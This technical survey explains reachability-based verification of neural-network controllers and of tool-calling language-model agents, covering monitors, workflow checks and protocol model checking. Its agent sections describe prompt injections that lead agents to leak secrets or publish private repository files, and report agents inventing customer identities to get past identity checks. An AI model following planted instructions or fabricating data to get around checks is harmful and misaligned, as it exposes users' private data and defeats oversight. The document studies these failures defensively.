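With the single cell [0, 1), the analysis must allow both actions everywhere in the cell. It therefore includes a move from 0.9 to 1.4, which the real agent never makes, and raises a false alarm. Splitting the cell at 0.5 leaves one action in each half, so no transition leads to [1, 2).

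The position of the cut matters more here than the size of the cells. If three equal cells cover [0, 1), the middle one runs from 1/3 to 2/3 and contains states on both sides of 0.5. A move takes it to [5/6, 7/6), which overlaps the unsafe cell. Even 101 equal cells produce the false alarm, because one of them still straddles 0.5. The real agent can stop arbitrarily close to 1, so even a slight overestimate of its position can reach the unsafe region. If the unsafe region began at 1.1, any grid with cells no wider than 0.05 would avoid the false alarm.

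### What a network verifier computes

A network that chooses among a few actions usually gives each one a score, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. In the example, a network could score "stop" as 0 and "move" as 0.5 − x, with ties going to "stop". On [0, 1), the score for "move" lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the agent could take either action, depending on x. On [0.5, 1), that score is never above 0, so the agent always takes "stop".

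Real networks have several layers, and most verifiers assume that the hidden units are ReLUs, which replace negative results with 0. The simplest verifiers compute a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer, but this discards the dependencies between quantities. If x lies between 0 and 1 and the network subtracts x from itself, plain ranges give a result between −1 and 1 instead of 0. ReluVal also carries formulas in x, so that such terms cancel, and divides the region further if the resulting range is still too wide. Reluplex searches for a state in which the network chooses a given action, or proves that there is none.

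Julian and Kochenderfer compared ReluVal and Reluplex on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb out. On a grid of 341,523 cells, ReluVal found the possible actions in 73 seconds on one processor, while Reluplex took almost 16 hours. They also tried 100 random states in each cell, which took 173 seconds and missed one action in one cell. That omission would have been enough to leave transitions out of the model and invalidate a proof. Fewer than 1 per cent of the cells allowed more than one action, so the policy's choices added little uncertainty.

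### Why a safe cell model means a safe system

Let π(x) be the policy's action in state x, and f(x, a) the next state after action a. Let A(c) be the set of actions that the verifier reports for cell c, and R(c, a) the region computed for action a. For every state x in c, the construction guarantees that

- π(x) is in A(c), and
- f(x, a) is in R(c, a) for every action a in A(c).

Let x₀, x₁, …, x_N be any real run, and let cₖ be the cell that contains xₖ. Then c₀ is initial because it contains an initial state. At each step, the action a = π(xₖ) is in A(cₖ), so the next state xₖ₊₁ lies in R(cₖ, a). Since cₖ₊₁ contains xₖ₊₁, it touches R(cₖ, a), so the model has a transition from cₖ to cₖ₊₁. By induction, c₀, c₁, …, c_N is a run of the cell model. If x_N were unsafe, c_N would be an unsafe cell, and the search would have found it. Therefore, if the search finds no unsafe cell, the real system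 is safe.

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) calls this matching of real steps with model steps a simulation relation. The relation also holds under wind, sensor noise and other disturbances, provided that A(c) and R(c, a) allow for them. The proof applies only to the moments when the model takes a step. If steps are one second apart, a vehicle that is safe at every step could still hit an obstacle in between, so the unsafe set needs a margin for movement within a step.

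### False paths and refinement

The argument does not work in reverse, because a path to an unsafe cell in the model may be spurious, meaning that the real system cannot follow it. In the undivided example, the model has a transition from [0, 1) to [1, 2) that no real state can make, since the agent moves only if it is below 0.5, but a move ends in [1, 2) only if it starts at 0.5 or above. A longer path can also be spurious because it enters a cell at one end and leaves it from the other.

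To find out, a program can follow the path with real states. It starts with the initial states in the first cell, keeps those successors that lie in the second cell, and continues along the path. If any states remain at the end, the program has found a real counterexample and the system is unsafe. If none remain after some step, the program splits the cell before that step to separate the states that together made the step look possible. Of the states in the example's cell, the policy moves from those in [0, 0.5), but a move would reach [1, 2) only from those in [0.5, 1), so the program cuts the cell at 0.5. It then recomputes the affected transitions and searches again.

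Researchers call this loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Each round removes a false path without splitting every cell in the grid. However, the loop may never end, because a cell in a continuous space can always be split again.

Following a path exactly through a neural network takes a lot of computation, and there are simpler rules for choosing which cells to split. For mountain car, Julian and Kochenderfer wanted to prove that the car reaches the goal from any starting state. In the model, the car could stay forever in a cell that has a transition to itself, so they split every such cell until the transition disappeared. The resulting proof holds for disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full power. In simulations with worst-case disturbances, the car still reached the goal when the disturbance was below half of full power, and they attribute part of this gap to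 the size of the cells.

Tabbara and colleagues study the case where the designer can still choose the controls, and compute a lower and an upper bound for each cell. If the lower bound is positive, the system can reach its target safely from every point in the cell. If there are finitely many controls and the upper bound is zero or less, it cannot do so from any point in the cell. Only cells that meet neither condition need to be split.

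In predicate abstraction, the modeller lists conditions, and all states that satisfy the same ones form a cell, which need not be a box. For the agent on the line, "x is below 0.5" and "x is below 1" are enough. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) describes how Vinzent and colleagues applied this method to neural policies in 2022. They built only the transitions between cells that the policy allows and checked whether any reachable cell was unsafe. On planning problems, this worked better than predicate abstraction that ignores the policy, and it applied to more problems than listing the states or bounded model checking. However, the user had to supply the conditions, and a poor choice left false alarms that the method could not remove by itself.

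### Aircraft collision avoidance

In 2019 Julian and Kochenderfer applied the cell method to aircraft. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, looks up its decisions in a table too large for some aircraft computers. A neural network can approximate the table in a small fraction of the space, but it may give different advice in some situations. In VerticalCAS, their imitation of an early version of ACAS X, networks totalling 103 kilobytes replaced a table of 1.22 gigabytes and gave the same advice 94.9 per cent of the time. They used the cell method to check whether the other 5.1 per cent could cause a collision.

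VerticalCAS advises the pilot once a second, for example to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Its state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, and the previous advice. The unsafe states are near collisions, in which the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

A second study, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019), repeated the analysis and added HorizontalCAS, which advises turns. The HorizontalCAS state consists of the other aircraft's position in two coordinates, its relative heading, the time until loss of vertical separation, and the previous advice.

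| | VerticalCAS, first study | VerticalCAS, second study | HorizontalCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 20 units | 9, with 5 hidden layers of 25 units | 40, with 5 hidden layers of 25 units |
| Cells | 3.65 million in all | 653,600 for each network | 74.1 million for each network |
| Verifier | Reluplex | ReluVal | ReluVal |
| Processor time for the verifier | 175 hours | 5.5 hours | 227 hours |
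| Time covered | 40 seconds | unlimited | unlimited |
| Verdict | safe within the assumed limits | safe within the assumed limits | safe within the assumed limits |

In the mountain car problem, the verifier took nearly all the computation time, while computing the reachable sets took only a couple of seconds. A faster verifier, ReluVal, made the larger aircraft analysis possible. It solved the VerticalCAS queries about 50 times faster than Reluplex had, even though the networks were slightly larger.

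The first study ended when the countdown reached 0, but the other aircraft may then be flying alongside at the same speed, and the danger can last indefinitely. So the second study kept computing the exactly-N sets, one for each second. Because the countdown stays at 0, the same rule produces each set from the previous one, and once two consecutive sets are equal, all later sets are equal too. The sets contained no near collisions and stopped changing 29 seconds after the countdown ended for VerticalCAS and 115 seconds after for HorizontalCAS. Exactly-N sets can also alternate forever, like those of the robot on the ring, but they converged in all of Julian and Kochenderfer's experiments.

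The verdicts depend on narrow assumptions about how people fly. In VerticalCAS, the other aircraft stays level. The designers' model of the pilot allowed accelerations of up to 10.7 feet per second squared in either direction when there was no advice to follow. The proof started with a limit of 3. Julian and Kochenderfer widened all the limits step by step until the proof failed:

| Added to each limit (feet per second squared) | Smallest vertical separation when the countdown ends | Proved safe? |
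|---|---|---|
| 0 | 390 feet | yes |
| 2 | 215 feet | yes |
| 4 | 113 feet | yes |
| 5 | 101 feet | yes |
| 6 | 12 feet | no |

The last row does not prove that the aircraft can come so close, because the path to that cell may be spurious.

Some alarms did reflect a plausible fault. When the pilot could take up to three seconds to respond, near collisions became reachable. A pilot told to descend might still be following an older instruction to climb. Once the aircraft had passed above the intruder, the network would switch its advice back to climbing, but the delayed pilot might then begin the descent advised earlier. Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against reversing the advice more than once, and the analysis found no near collision. The state then had to include the recent advice and the number of reversals.

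The proof for HorizontalCAS tolerated less error. When both aircraft turned exactly as modeled, it guaranteed a separation of 1,046 feet. The aircraft approach each other by at most 385 feet in a second, so this leaves enough margin for their movement between steps. But the proof failed with even slightly wider limits on the turns. With networks retrained to give warnings more often, it held for turn-rate deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. With a position error of up to 5 per cent, the verifier took about a hundred times longer and the proof failed, because in many cells the network could advise either a strong left or a strong right turn. The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because small errors in the model let the intruder get slightly closer at every step.

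### A robot that measures distances with lasers

The collision avoidance networks receive the state directly, whereas Sun and colleagues studied a robot whose network receives distance measurements from a laser scanner. A measurement can change abruptly when a small movement makes a beam miss the corner of an obstacle. They therefore drew the cells so that, within each one, each beam always hits the same edge of the same obstacle. The measurements inside a cell are then a linear function of the robot's position. For 298 beams and obstacles with 12 corners in total, drawing the cells took 87 seconds and produced 142,487 regions.

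Their program starts with a transition between every pair of cells and removes the ones that a solver proves impossible. Each query contains the measurements, the network and the robot's motion together, so a transition remains only if the robot can make it from at least one real state. This avoids the false alarm in the example on the line, where the analysis combined the action from one state with the position of another. Paths of more than one transition can still be spurious. A backward fixed point from the obstacles then gives the cells from which the robot might crash, and every starting state in the remaining cells is safe.

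The network accounts for most of the computation. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so 32 of them have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. In one region, Sun and colleagues found that only 11 of these could occur. Ruling out the others in advance cut most transition checks from more than the one-hour time limit to less than 20 seconds. Finding the possible combinations took longer for deeper networks. It took about three and a half hours for 62 neurons in three hidden layers, but less than two and a half hours for 702 neurons in one. The method also needs an exact map, linear motion and a scanner that always faces the same way.

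### Camera images

Dividing the space of possible images into cells is infeasible. A greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 brightness values, and splitting the range of each value in half gives 2¹²⁸ cells. Most of these cells contain only visual noise, and no formula describes the ones that look like a runway.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a controller that uses a wing-mounted camera to steer a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second. They replaced the camera with a second neural network, a generator. It takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two extra numbers that stand for other variations, such as how much of the centre line is visible, and produces a matching image. Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives one network with four inputs,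 and an ordinary verifier can find the smallest and largest steering angle for each cell.

Katz and colleagues divided position and heading into 128 intervals each, which gave 16,384 cells, and allowed every value of the two extra numbers within a fixed range. A backward computation showed that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The undecided cells on the runway were near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards. A forward computation started with the aircraft anywhere on the runway and a heading error below 10 degrees. The reachable sets stopped changing after 16 seconds, by which time the aircraft was near the centre line.

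The generator may not produce every image that the camera can record. A missing image has the same effect as a missing transition. The controller might steer off the runway when the camera records that image, and the proof would still succeed. Unrealistic images from the generator are less serious, because they can only add false alarms.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only the images the generator can produce. To measure how well these cover the 10,000 training images, they computed the distance from each training image to the nearest image in the generator's range. The results showed that one of two candidate generators mostly produced views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered much of what the camera sees. They used the other generator, whose worst match differed from the training image only in the angle of a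 line at the edge of the runway.

This test answers only part of the objection. A small distance between two images does not guarantee that the controller gives similar outputs for both. Allowing some noise around each generated image would help, and Katz and colleagues plan to do this. The training images are a bigger problem, because all came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway. The distance test cannot detect a kind of image that is missing from the training set, such as a wet runway at night. The proof is therefore good evidence about the controller in simulation, but much weaker evidence about a real aircraft.

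### What the methods can handle now

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) finds that the tools for checking single decisions are the most mature. There are no standard benchmarks for checking behaviour over many steps, so no single figure can show how large a network or how long a period the tools can cover. The proofs described above divide two or three continuous quantities into cells, not counting a countdown. Tabbara and colleagues divide five, but without a neural policy. With 100 intervals for each quantity, three quantities give a million cells, five give 10 billion and ten give 10²⁰.

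Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that researchers have largely turned away from fixed cells for this reason. Many now use set propagation, which encloses the current states in a single shape, such as a box or a polytope, and computes a new shape at every step. The amount of computation no longer grows with the number of grid cells, but errors can build up. Suppose a system rotates a square by 45 degrees at every step, and the program draws an upright box around the result each time. The box's sides grow by a factor of about 1.41 per step, so after ten steps they are 32 times too long, although the real square has not grown.

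A neural network policy makes it harder to compute tight reachable sets. In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2022) applied a set-propagation tool to a system with two state variables. The allowance for error in the network's output grew from ±0.98 at the third step to ±4.47 at the fourth. They instead train networks with an extra first layer that replaces each state with the cell that contains it, so the network gives every state in a cell the same action. Running the network once per cell then gives its exact output for every state in that cell, which removes the need to propagate sets through the network, whatever its size or design. Tian and colleagues report that these networks performed about as well as ordinary ones and that their reachable sets were tighter and faster to compute. The method cannot verify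 a network already trained in the usual way.

Set propagation also requires an accurate model of the system's motion. According to Manganaris and colleagues, most successful demonstrations involve small simulated systems, such as simple quadrotors and simplified cars. Other methods handle larger systems by learning part of the proof. One such method trains a network to compute a barrier function, and the states where this function is negative form an inductive invariant. Training checks the invariant's conditions only at sampled states, so a solver still has to verify them everywhere else, which again limits the network's size.

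Faster methods for checking single decisions often give up some certainty. The reinforcement learning survey compares methods for finding every input on which a vertical collision avoidance network makes an unsafe choice. An exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one took 0.3 seconds but covered only 90.5 per cent of the unsafe inputs, with an error of 0.06 per cent. The probabilistic method is useful for finding where a policy needs more training, but a safety proof must also account for the remaining inputs.

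Modern policy architectures also limit what can be verified. A network with memory has an internal state that depends on everything it has observed, so the verifier has to determine which internal states can occur. If it includes too many, it raises false alarms about states that no sequence of observations could produce. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are even harder to verify because their computations do not split into the linear pieces that ReLU verifiers rely on. Manganaris and colleagues describe the first attempts to verify transformers with reachability methods, but most tools still target fairly small networks without memory.

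## Language-model agents that call tools

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as read files, search the web or send email. Network verifiers can't yet handle the large transformers behind these agents, but reachability analysis can be done without verifying the network. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) ignores the language model's internal state and models only its tool calls. This works if the surrounding software can intercept every call before it takes effect. Each state records what the calls have done so far, and a useful transition system may need only a few states.

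### A model of a data leak

Suppose an agent has tools to read a secret, read an untrusted web page and send a message. The page may contain instructions from an attacker, such as an order to email the secret to a certain address, and the language model may follow them. This attack requires both reads, because the agent gets the instructions from the page and the secret from the other tool. After both reads, any message might contain the secret, so sending one counts as a leak in the transition system.

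| State | After reading the secret | After reading the web page | After sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Secret | Web | Start |
| Secret | Secret | Both | Secret |
| Web | Both | Web | Web |
| Both | Both | Both | Leak |
| Leak | Leak | Leak | Leak |

If the agent may make any call at any time, the computation gives:

| N | New states | Size of the at-most-N set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 1 |
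| 1 | Secret, Web | 3 |
| 2 | Both | 4 |
| 3 | Leak | 5 |

The leak appears at step 3, and there are two shortest counterexamples because the agent can do the two reads in either order. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case on GitHub in which planted instructions caused an agent to read files in a private repository and then publish their contents.

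If a rule forbids sending after the agent has read the web page, the reachable set is {Start, Secret, Web, Both}. This set contains no unsafe state, and another step from it reaches no new states, so the proof covers runs of any length.

This rule is stricter than necessary, since sending from "Web" is harmless. The backward computation from "Leak" shows that blocking sends in "Both" is enough. But the stricter rule is easier to enforce, because the program that applies it only has to recognise web pages. Under the weaker rule, the program would also have to recognise secrets, which might be in any file.

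Both proofs assume that the model's states include everything the agent remembers. If every task begins with an empty memory, the modeller can add a transition from "Both" back to "Start" for each new task. If the agent keeps notes between tasks, that transition is wrong, because the agent could store a secret in its notes and send it in a later message.

The model can also raise false alarms, because a message sent after both reads may contain nothing secret. Doshi and colleagues avoid some of these by labelling pieces of data as private or public and tracking where each one goes. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and email the participants. If a user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, the agent can cause harm without any attacker by moving the meeting and telling a colleague why.

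One study modelled language-model agents that call tools in Alloy, a tool that searches all runs up to a chosen length. Without rules, Alloy quickly found a run in which private data reached an outside email address. With rules on data flow and user confirmation, it found no such run up to that length, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants.

Rules that are reasonable separately can conflict. As one cautious option, Doshi and colleagues mention blocking all email once the agent has listed the events. They also want the agent to email every participant immediately after each change. An agent that lists the events and then changes one would reach a dead end, with no permitted next call.

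### Three ways to model the language model

The leak model lets the agent make any call, although a real language model might never make most of them. The modeller can treat the language model in three ways:

| Treatment of the language model | What a safety proof covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free to make any allowed call | every language model | many false alarms |
| Queried in each reached state | one language model with fixed outputs and no memory | any change to the model or prompt requires a new check |
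| Assumed to follow a declared workflow or protocol | all runs that follow the declaration | the agent may depart from it |

### Allowing every call

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) represented the language model as a procedure with no body, which may return any action of a given type. They applied this to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, using an interface with four action types. Using the program verifier Dafny, they proved that the agent can read files only inside its workspace, call only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. The proof uses an inductive invariant, and Dafny checked each part in under three seconds.

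The proof still holds if the operator switches to a more capable language model, or to one that is trying to cause harm. *Agenra* (2026) takes a similar approach to authorising tool calls. Its rules are meant to hold even if the agent deliberately proposes calls that violate them, because the agent cannot change the rules or issue its own approvals.

These guarantees cover only effects that pass through the modelled interface. If a tool runs arbitrary shell commands, an agent could read the secret, fetch the web page and send a message in a single call. The leak model would need a transition straight from "Start" to "Leak", and a rule about the order of calls could not prevent the leak. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend narrow interfaces. Their method also cannot check whether a message is truthful, because that depends on its meaning.

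### Querying the language model in every state

Gross and colleagues queried the actual language model in each reached state to get the Frozen Lake results given earlier, where four of their five small models did far worse than the trained policy. They tested the same models on two other tasks. The numbers are the probabilities of failure:

| Task and failure | Trained policy | Language models |
|---|---|---|
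| Taxi runs out of fuel | 0 (252 states, 507 transitions) | 1 for three models, 0 for two (6 to 11 states) |
| Trader goes bankrupt | 0 (130 states, 377 transitions) | 0 for three models, 0.15 for one (48 to 691 states); one did not finish |

Building and checking the transition model took at most 5 seconds for the trained policies. For the language models it usually took between half a second and 11 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for their answers. The exception was a small version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. It took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake and was the one that did not finish the trading task within the five-hour limit.

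A language model can have a failure probability of 0 without doing the task well. The taxi prompt told the models to avoid running out of fuel but did not mention passengers. The software could also substitute a default action when an answer contained no valid one. DeepSeek-R1 reached only six states in the taxi task and gave two invalid answers, so the default action may explain part of its good result.

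The probabilities are exact only because Gross and colleagues fixed the random seeds, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. Language models normally choose each word at random, and nearly every word has some chance of being chosen. Unless the operator excludes unlikely words, every call has a positive probability, and the reachable set is the same as when every call is allowed. The models would differ only in how likely they are to fail. Calculating those likelihoods requires the probability of each answer, which the program running the models did not provide.

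The method takes much more computation when the agent has memory. The agents in these tests received only the current state, whereas most tool-calling agents also receive their earlier calls and the results. If each call can return one of three results, there are 59,049 possible histories after ten calls, each a different prompt. The number is far larger if the calls fetch web pages, because each fetch can return many more than three different texts.

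### Checking a workflow graph

Many agents run inside a workflow, a graph that fixes which step can follow which. A step may be a call to the language model, a tool or a person's approval. Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, extract this graph automatically from programs written in four agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Several of their checks are simple reachability computations:

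- A forward search from the entry shows whether a run can reach every exit.
- A backward search from the exits finds the steps from which a run can still finish. If the forward search reaches a step outside this set, a run can get stuck there.
- To find routes that bypass human approval, the program removes all approval steps and searches forwards again. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, the agent can use that tool without approval.

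To check rules about the order of steps, the program adds a monitor and searches pairs of a workflow step and a monitor state, as in the earlier example of approving messages.

One test workflow sorts incoming email. The developer added a step that drafts replies to ordinary messages but forgot to connect it to the step that sends them, so these replies never go out. The check returns the path from the entry to the stuck step. Conventional testing would find the fault only if it included one of these messages.

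Xavier and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 18 workflows, each with 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural faults and ten had no human approval step, although some of those ten may not have needed one. The benchmark includes faults on purpose, so these counts do not show how common such faults are in practice. The search found a missing review that did not show up in ten random runs of the same workflow. Checking a graph with 5,000 steps for structural faults took about a tenth of a second.

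The program treats every conditional branch as possible, so it can report paths that no real run could take. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The program can also misclassify steps when it extracts a LangGraph workflow, because it identifies a human step by looking for "human" in its name. It would classify a human step called "review" as a language-model step, which could raise a false alarm. More seriously, it could count a language-model step called "humanize_text" as human approval and miss that the workflow has none.

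A workflow graph also doesn't specify the order of calls within a single step. If the language model can call all three tools from the leak example in one step, the analysis has to allow for those calls in any order.

### Checking a protocol for several agents

When several agents work at the same time, they can reach a deadlock, where each waits for another and none can continue. For example, one agent may lock the code repository and wait for the build server while another locks the build server and waits for the repository.

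In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a protocol for each of 48 tasks, specifying the steps of every agent. The model checker TLC then searched each protocol's reachable states for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks or unread messages left over at the end. If TLC found a violation, Claude used the counterexample to repair the protocol. Where an agent would have to decide something, such as whether to approve a draft, the protocol listed the options and TLC followed all of them.

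Thirty of the protocols passed on the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The smallest final model had 30 states and the largest had 7.7 million. TLC checked each one in under 60 seconds, and most in under a second.

The largest model describes seven agents writing a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The data analyst answered one request from each researcher and then stopped. When the reviewer asked a researcher for changes, the researcher sent the analyst another request and waited forever for the answer. The reviewer then waited for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. In the repaired protocol, the analyst keeps working until every researcher has finished.

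To keep the models finite, Xia and colleagues limited each message queue, normally to three messages. TLC reports any run that would exceed the limit as a violation, so the limit cannot silently hide a fault. However, five of the 29 repairs came after TLC ran out of time. These repairs lowered the limit or simplified how agents retry failed steps, while the running system kept the full retries. A proof for a simplified model may therefore not cover everything the real agents can do. The simplifications also partly explain the short checking times.

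The agents can also depart from the verified order of steps when they run. They receive the steps in their prompts, and a monitor blocks messages and locks that the protocol does not declare, but nothing enforces the order. Xia and colleagues compared verified protocols with ones that had failed the check, in 270 runs on 15 tasks. With the failed protocols, 31.1 per cent of runs ended in deadlock or in livelock, where agents keep acting without making progress, compared with 14.1 per cent with the verified protocols.

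If the agents had followed the verified steps exactly, the proof would have ruled out deadlocks within the limits of the model. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that did not follow the steps in order. TLC did not check for livelock, so it could still have occurred even if the agents had followed every step exactly.

They also tried stricter and looser enforcement on all 48 tasks, with GPT-5 mini running the agents:

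| Setup | Runs that met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompts, without the monitor | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Group chat without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but finished far fewer tasks than the monitor, because it could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

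### What happens after a blocked call

Blocking a call prevents one violation but does not give the agent another way to finish its task. As with the one-step filter on Frozen Lake, the agent may already be in a state with no safe way forward.

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* highlights an experiment in which a safety check blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. The experiment comes from Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, who tested two fairly small open models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A task could also succeed unsafely, for example if the agent changed an order without verifying the customer's identity. The table shows the percentage of tasks in each category:

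| Model and setting | Safe success, without check → with check | Unsafe success, without check → with check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0 → 0.0 | 22.7 → 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0 → 0.6 | 21.2 → 20.9 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7 → 4.7 | 28.0 → 20.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6 → 2.9 | 2.3 → 2.6 |

Safe success was already close to zero without the check and did not fall in any setting when the check was added, so the table does not support the survey's claim that enforcement reduces safe success. The experiment shows that this kind of check is not enough to make weak agents safe. The agents with the check, which also had a separate planning stage, used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (units of text).

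The most common violation in the shop was inventing a customer's details. In one run, the customer declined to give any, so the agent tried "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. The survey describes such inventions as a way around blocked calls, but this run had no safety check. In runs that had one, the check was the same language model as the agent with a different prompt. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that such checks struggle to tell where an identifier came from, and suggest a fixed rule that rejects any identifier not returned by an earlier tool call. After the language-model check had made three rejections in one turn, the agent's last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in only 28 episodes and made almost no difference to the results.

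Agents do better when software helps them find a permitted action. The survey describes Agent-C, a system that makes the language model generate a compliant call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, the share of runs that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and task success rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a whole plan before the agent makes its first call. The plan is a transition system whose steps have conditions, such as "cancel only if the booking is less than 24 hours old". The Dafny verifier checks that every call meets its tool's requirements, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the policy. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a flight booking without first checking whether the passenger has already flown. If Dafny cannot verify the whole plan after several repairs, the agent uses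 the best partly verified version.

A monitor also checks each call while the agent works. If it blocks one, the agent can look at the remaining steps of the plan for another route. On 207 tasks with four language models, He and colleagues report no policy violations and, on average, 1.7 times the task success of the best alternative. The success rate is the more informative result. The monitor blocks any call that would break the formal rules, so the absence of violations follows from the design if the rules express the policy correctly.

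### Errors in the rules

Policies are usually written in ordinary language, and a language model often translates them into formal rules. The survey reports results for translating descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language. GPT-4o produced valid PDDL in 96.1 per cent of cases, but only 24.8 per cent of its translations had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2 per cent on meaning. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current models. A checker may still accept a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, and its proof would then not show that the agent follows the intended policy.

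In the leak example, the rule "never send a message after reading the secret and the web page" leaves unclear whether the order of the reads matters. If the formal version covers only runs that read the secret first, the checker will not flag an agent that reads the web page, then the secret, and then sends a message.

*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles written policies into checks on tool calls, reports two failures of this sort. It was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. In one case, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to create a calendar event because the compiled rule was weaker than the written one. Compiling the rule more accurately would have prevented this. In the other case, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named. The written policy did not forbid this, so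 compiling it more accurately would not have helped.

The survey also rates how certain the evidence is for nine main claims. Seven receive the lowest rating, "Very Low", which means larger studies would probably produce substantially different figures. These include the PDDL results, the experiment on blocked calls and the speed of checking workflow graphs. The remaining two claims receive a "Moderate" rating. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 per cent on a broad safety benchmark. The other is that language models write syntactically correct temporal logic, a language for rules about time and order, more than 90 per cent of the time.

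For now, people have to compare the formal rules with the written policy. He and colleagues let a language model draft the rules, then went through the policy clause by clause and added the missing rules. They could do this once for each domain and reuse the rules for every task in it.

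## Checking a claimed safety result

A report that no unsafe state is reachable may contain little more than a verdict and a state count. To judge it, a reader needs to know what the program searched, whether the search could have found a fault, and how well the model matches the real system. Four recent publications give enough detail to answer most of these questions. All four use TLC, the model checker that Xia and colleagues ran on their agent protocols.

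*Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) presents a protocol in which AI agents attach a record to each claim they make, so that an auditor can check it later. *OxyMake* (Sérié, 2026) describes a program that runs the steps of a data analysis and reuses results that are still valid. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives rules for agents that pass parts of a spending budget to other agents. *UFO³* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a user's request into tasks and assigns them to agents on several devices.

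### Unfinished searches

TLC keeps a queue of states it has yet to expand, and it prints the number left when it stops. Only a zero means it has covered every reachable state of the model. Kadaboina checked three small models, and each search ended with an empty queue and no violations, after 2,345, 4,601 and 31,617 distinct states. The published total of 38,563 is the sum of the counts from these separate searches.

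The search of a larger model, with three claims instead of two, ran out of computing power after checking 166 million states without finding a violation. That is over 5,000 times as many states as the largest finished search covered, but it is not a proof, because any of the remaining states could be a violation. On the lake, the goal-seeking policy likewise cannot reach a hole in its first five steps but can reach one at the sixth.

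An unfinished breadth-first search proves safety up to the last depth it completed. To use this result, a reader needs to know that depth as well as the number of states.

### Bounds on the model

A finished search covers only the sizes that the modeller chose:

| Model | Bounds | Distinct states | Finished? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pramāṇa, three small models | 2 claims, 6 entries in the audit trail | 31,617 in the largest | yes |
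| Pramāṇa, larger model | 3 claims, 2 agents, 2 verifiers | over 166 million | no |
| OxyMake, claiming jobs | 3 sessions, 2 jobs | 1,663,056 | yes |
| Budget delegation, settling payments | 2 budget units, 2 actors | 16,592 | yes |
| UFO³ | 3 tasks, 3 devices, 2 queued events | 7,168 | yes |

Some bounds cut runs short, and TLC still reports success without exploring the states beyond them. In Pramāṇa, a claim that an agent issues, verifies and shows to a user leaves three entries in the audit trail, so a limit of six entries leaves room for two complete claims. In UFO³, there are three tasks, but the queue for reports of finished and failed tasks has room for only two, so the search never covers the case in which all three reports arrive before the system handles any. Xia and colleagues avoided this problem by making TLC report any run that would exceed their limit.

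Small models are still useful, because many errors in concurrent systems can occur with only two or three participants. But a search with three sessions proves nothing about four. Extending the result to more sessions takes a further argument, such as the proofs by Cao and colleagues that an invariant holds for any number of computers.

### Checks that cannot fail

A successful check means little if no fault could have made it fail. Sérié tested whether the check could fail by introducing two known defects. OxyMake lets several sessions share a list of jobs, and a session can take over a job from another that seems to have stopped. If the old session resumes, it must not record the job as finished. For one of the defects, Sérié removed the condition that prevents this, and the model checker TLC found the violation.

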